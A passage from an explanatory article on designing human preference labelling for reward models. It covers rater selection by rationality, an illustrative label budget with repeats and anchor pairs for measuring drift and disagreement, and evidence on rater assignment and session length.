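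2. Choose the combination with the highest score.
3. Ask that rater for a label.
4. Re-estimate the weights with the new label included.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational rater isn't always the most informative. The first factor shows why:

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.235 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

For a small gap, the rater with a β of 2 is the best choice. For a large gap, that rater almost always picks the better response, so their answer is predictable and doesn't help measure the gap. The ideal rater for measuring a gap picks the better response about 92% of the time.

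Liu and colleagues suggest that people from outside law may therefore have valuable insights into legal questions. The theorem doesn't support that interpretation, because all raters in the model have the same preferences. Less rational raters are useful only because their mistakes reveal the size of the gap, and only if those mistakes follow the logistic formula.

The researchers compared their method with choosing only the query, choosing only the rater, and choosing both at random. In a simulation with 20 raters, five topics and 1,000 labels, they measured the error in the estimated weights. On PRISM, they used 5,000 labels and had each reward model pick the best of two to four responses, then averaged the scores people had given its picks. The two PRISM columns show results for labels collected in batches of 50 and 100.

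| What the algorithm chooses | Error in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Query only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The advantage is large in the simulation, where the raters behave exactly as the model assumes. On PRISM, the joint method beat random choice by 1.0 and 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, and choosing only the query did worse than random. Some other tests showed larger gains. On one set of easy comparisons, the joint method picked the better response 91% of the time, compared with 79% for random choice.

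PRISM is a limited test of rater selection. Liu and colleagues sorted the raters into 14 groups, so the algorithm chose groups rather than individual raters. The raters also scored responses to their own prompts, so the data can't show how people from a different group would have scored those responses.

The method also requires an estimate of each rater's rationality, β, before it starts. Liu and colleagues estimated β from preference data for 14 groups and 22 topics, then treated the estimates as fixed. A new project would need labels for this in addition to its main budget. Liu and colleagues also set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. Setting the scale requires fixing only one value, so fixing all of them also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

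In simulations, the method still worked when the researchers added random errors to the β values, but they tested only upward errors, and they didn't test a rater whose β changes during the project. The algorithm also doesn't limit how many queries one person gets, and it treats each label from the same person as independent, so it could overload a few raters without accounting for the lost information. Karger and colleagues' result also applies here, because knowing who is reliable helps a developer only if the same raters come back.

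### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer is training a reward model with 20 raters, who each answer 500 queries in ten sessions over five weeks. Most of the labels should go to new pairs, each labelled once, but the developer can't tell from these whether a reversed preference comes from a slip, a change of mind or a difference between raters. The following invented plan uses a fifth of the labels to distinguish these causes.

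| Use | Labels | Share | What it measures | New comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 new pairs, one rater each | 8,000 | 80% | What raters prefer | 0 |
| 250 new pairs, four raters each | 1,000 | 10% | Disagreement and each rater's reliability | 750 |
| Hidden repeats | 600 | 6% | Within-rater inconsistency and individual drift | 600 |
| 20 anchor pairs, all raters | 400 | 4% | Carelessness and shared drift | 400 |

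The plan covers 8,250 new pairs instead of 10,000. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, the error will be about 10% larger. The actual increase is a little smaller because the overlapping and repeated labels also provide some information about preferences.

Each rater judges 50 of the overlap pairs. By Karger and colleagues' threshold, this is enough for a rater model to beat a majority vote unless the raters are so poor that their average squared margin is below about 0.08, which is equivalent to every rater being right 64% of the time. Two raters typically share only about eight items, so the overlap can't show much about any two particular people.

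The developer should draw the hidden repeats from the overlap pairs, so that it can compare disagreement within and between raters on the same items, and should reverse the order of the two responses in each repeat. Each rater gets 30 repeats, half in the same session and half at least two weeks later. If the later repeats match the rater's first answers less often than the same-session repeats do, the rater's standards may have changed, but the rater may also have remembered some answers within the session. Changes that mostly favour one kind of response would be better evidence of drift.

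If overall test–retest agreement is 80%, 600 repeats are enough to measure it to within about three percentage points, but 30 repeats measure one rater's agreement only to within about 14 points. The developer should therefore use partial pooling to estimate each rater's agreement and not dismiss someone over a few reversals.

*Anchors* are fixed pairs whose expected answers the developer records before the project starts. Ten of the 20 should have a clear right answer, to catch people who aren't reading. The other ten should make raters choose between two good qualities, such as confidence and caution. These have no right answer, but they can reveal a shift in standards across the whole team.

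Every rater sees each anchor once, two per session and in a different random order, so that the developer can compare early answers with late ones without anyone remembering a pair. If all 20 raters changed as much as Ruth did, a net shift of about 22 percentage points, the developer could probably detect it from the ten competing pairs, but would probably miss a shift of five points. A developer who expects small shifts would need several times as many anchors.

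Some employers also use questions with known answers to decide whom to pay or keep. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats care as a choice raters make, which a good incentive scheme should encourage. This is reasonable for the ten clear anchors. Using the competing pairs in the same way would punish raters for changing their minds, and the developer would lose the evidence of drift.

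The developer can change the shares as labels come in. If the first 2,000 labels show that raters disagree with one another no more than they disagree with their own earlier labels, the team has little lasting disagreement, and the developer can move most of the overlap budget to new pairs. If they disagree with one another much more, finding out why is more useful than collecting further repeats. The overlap pairs should be chosen at random, not by an algorithm that selects its own queries, so that the developer can compare one week with the next.

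### Grouping, random order and session limits

Riley and colleagues tested several ways of assigning translations to raters. The most useful was to give one rater every system's translation of the same document. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stability of the system ranking compared with assigning translations freely. A rater who is harsh or dislikes a particular style then affects all the systems on that document, as in a pairwise comparison.

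Adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, mostly when the assignment was poor. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the work. Two English–Chinese raters ordered a pair of systems the same way only about 65% of the time on a single document, but about 92% over all the documents they shared. Raters who each saw many documents therefore gave similar rankings, while dividing the documents among raters added noise. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, with clear instructions and training to reduce this noise. For preference labels, equal workloads also limit the influence of any one person's taste.

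Random ordering spreads the errors from drift and fatigue evenly across models, so they don't look like differences between the models. The case for it rests more on logic than on experiments with preference raters. An algorithm that chooses queries based on earlier answers can shuffle them only within a batch, so it depends more on the anchors.

Limits on session length are a common precaution. Trainee radiologists recovered around midday, which suggests that breaks help but doesn't show how many chatbot comparisons a person can judge well in one sitting. The developer could test a limit by randomly assigning ten raters to sessions of 50 queries and ten to sessions of 100, then comparing how the two groups answer the clear anchors. With only 200 such answers, the test might detect a fall as large as Marek's, from 90% to 70%, but detecting a smaller one would require more anchors.
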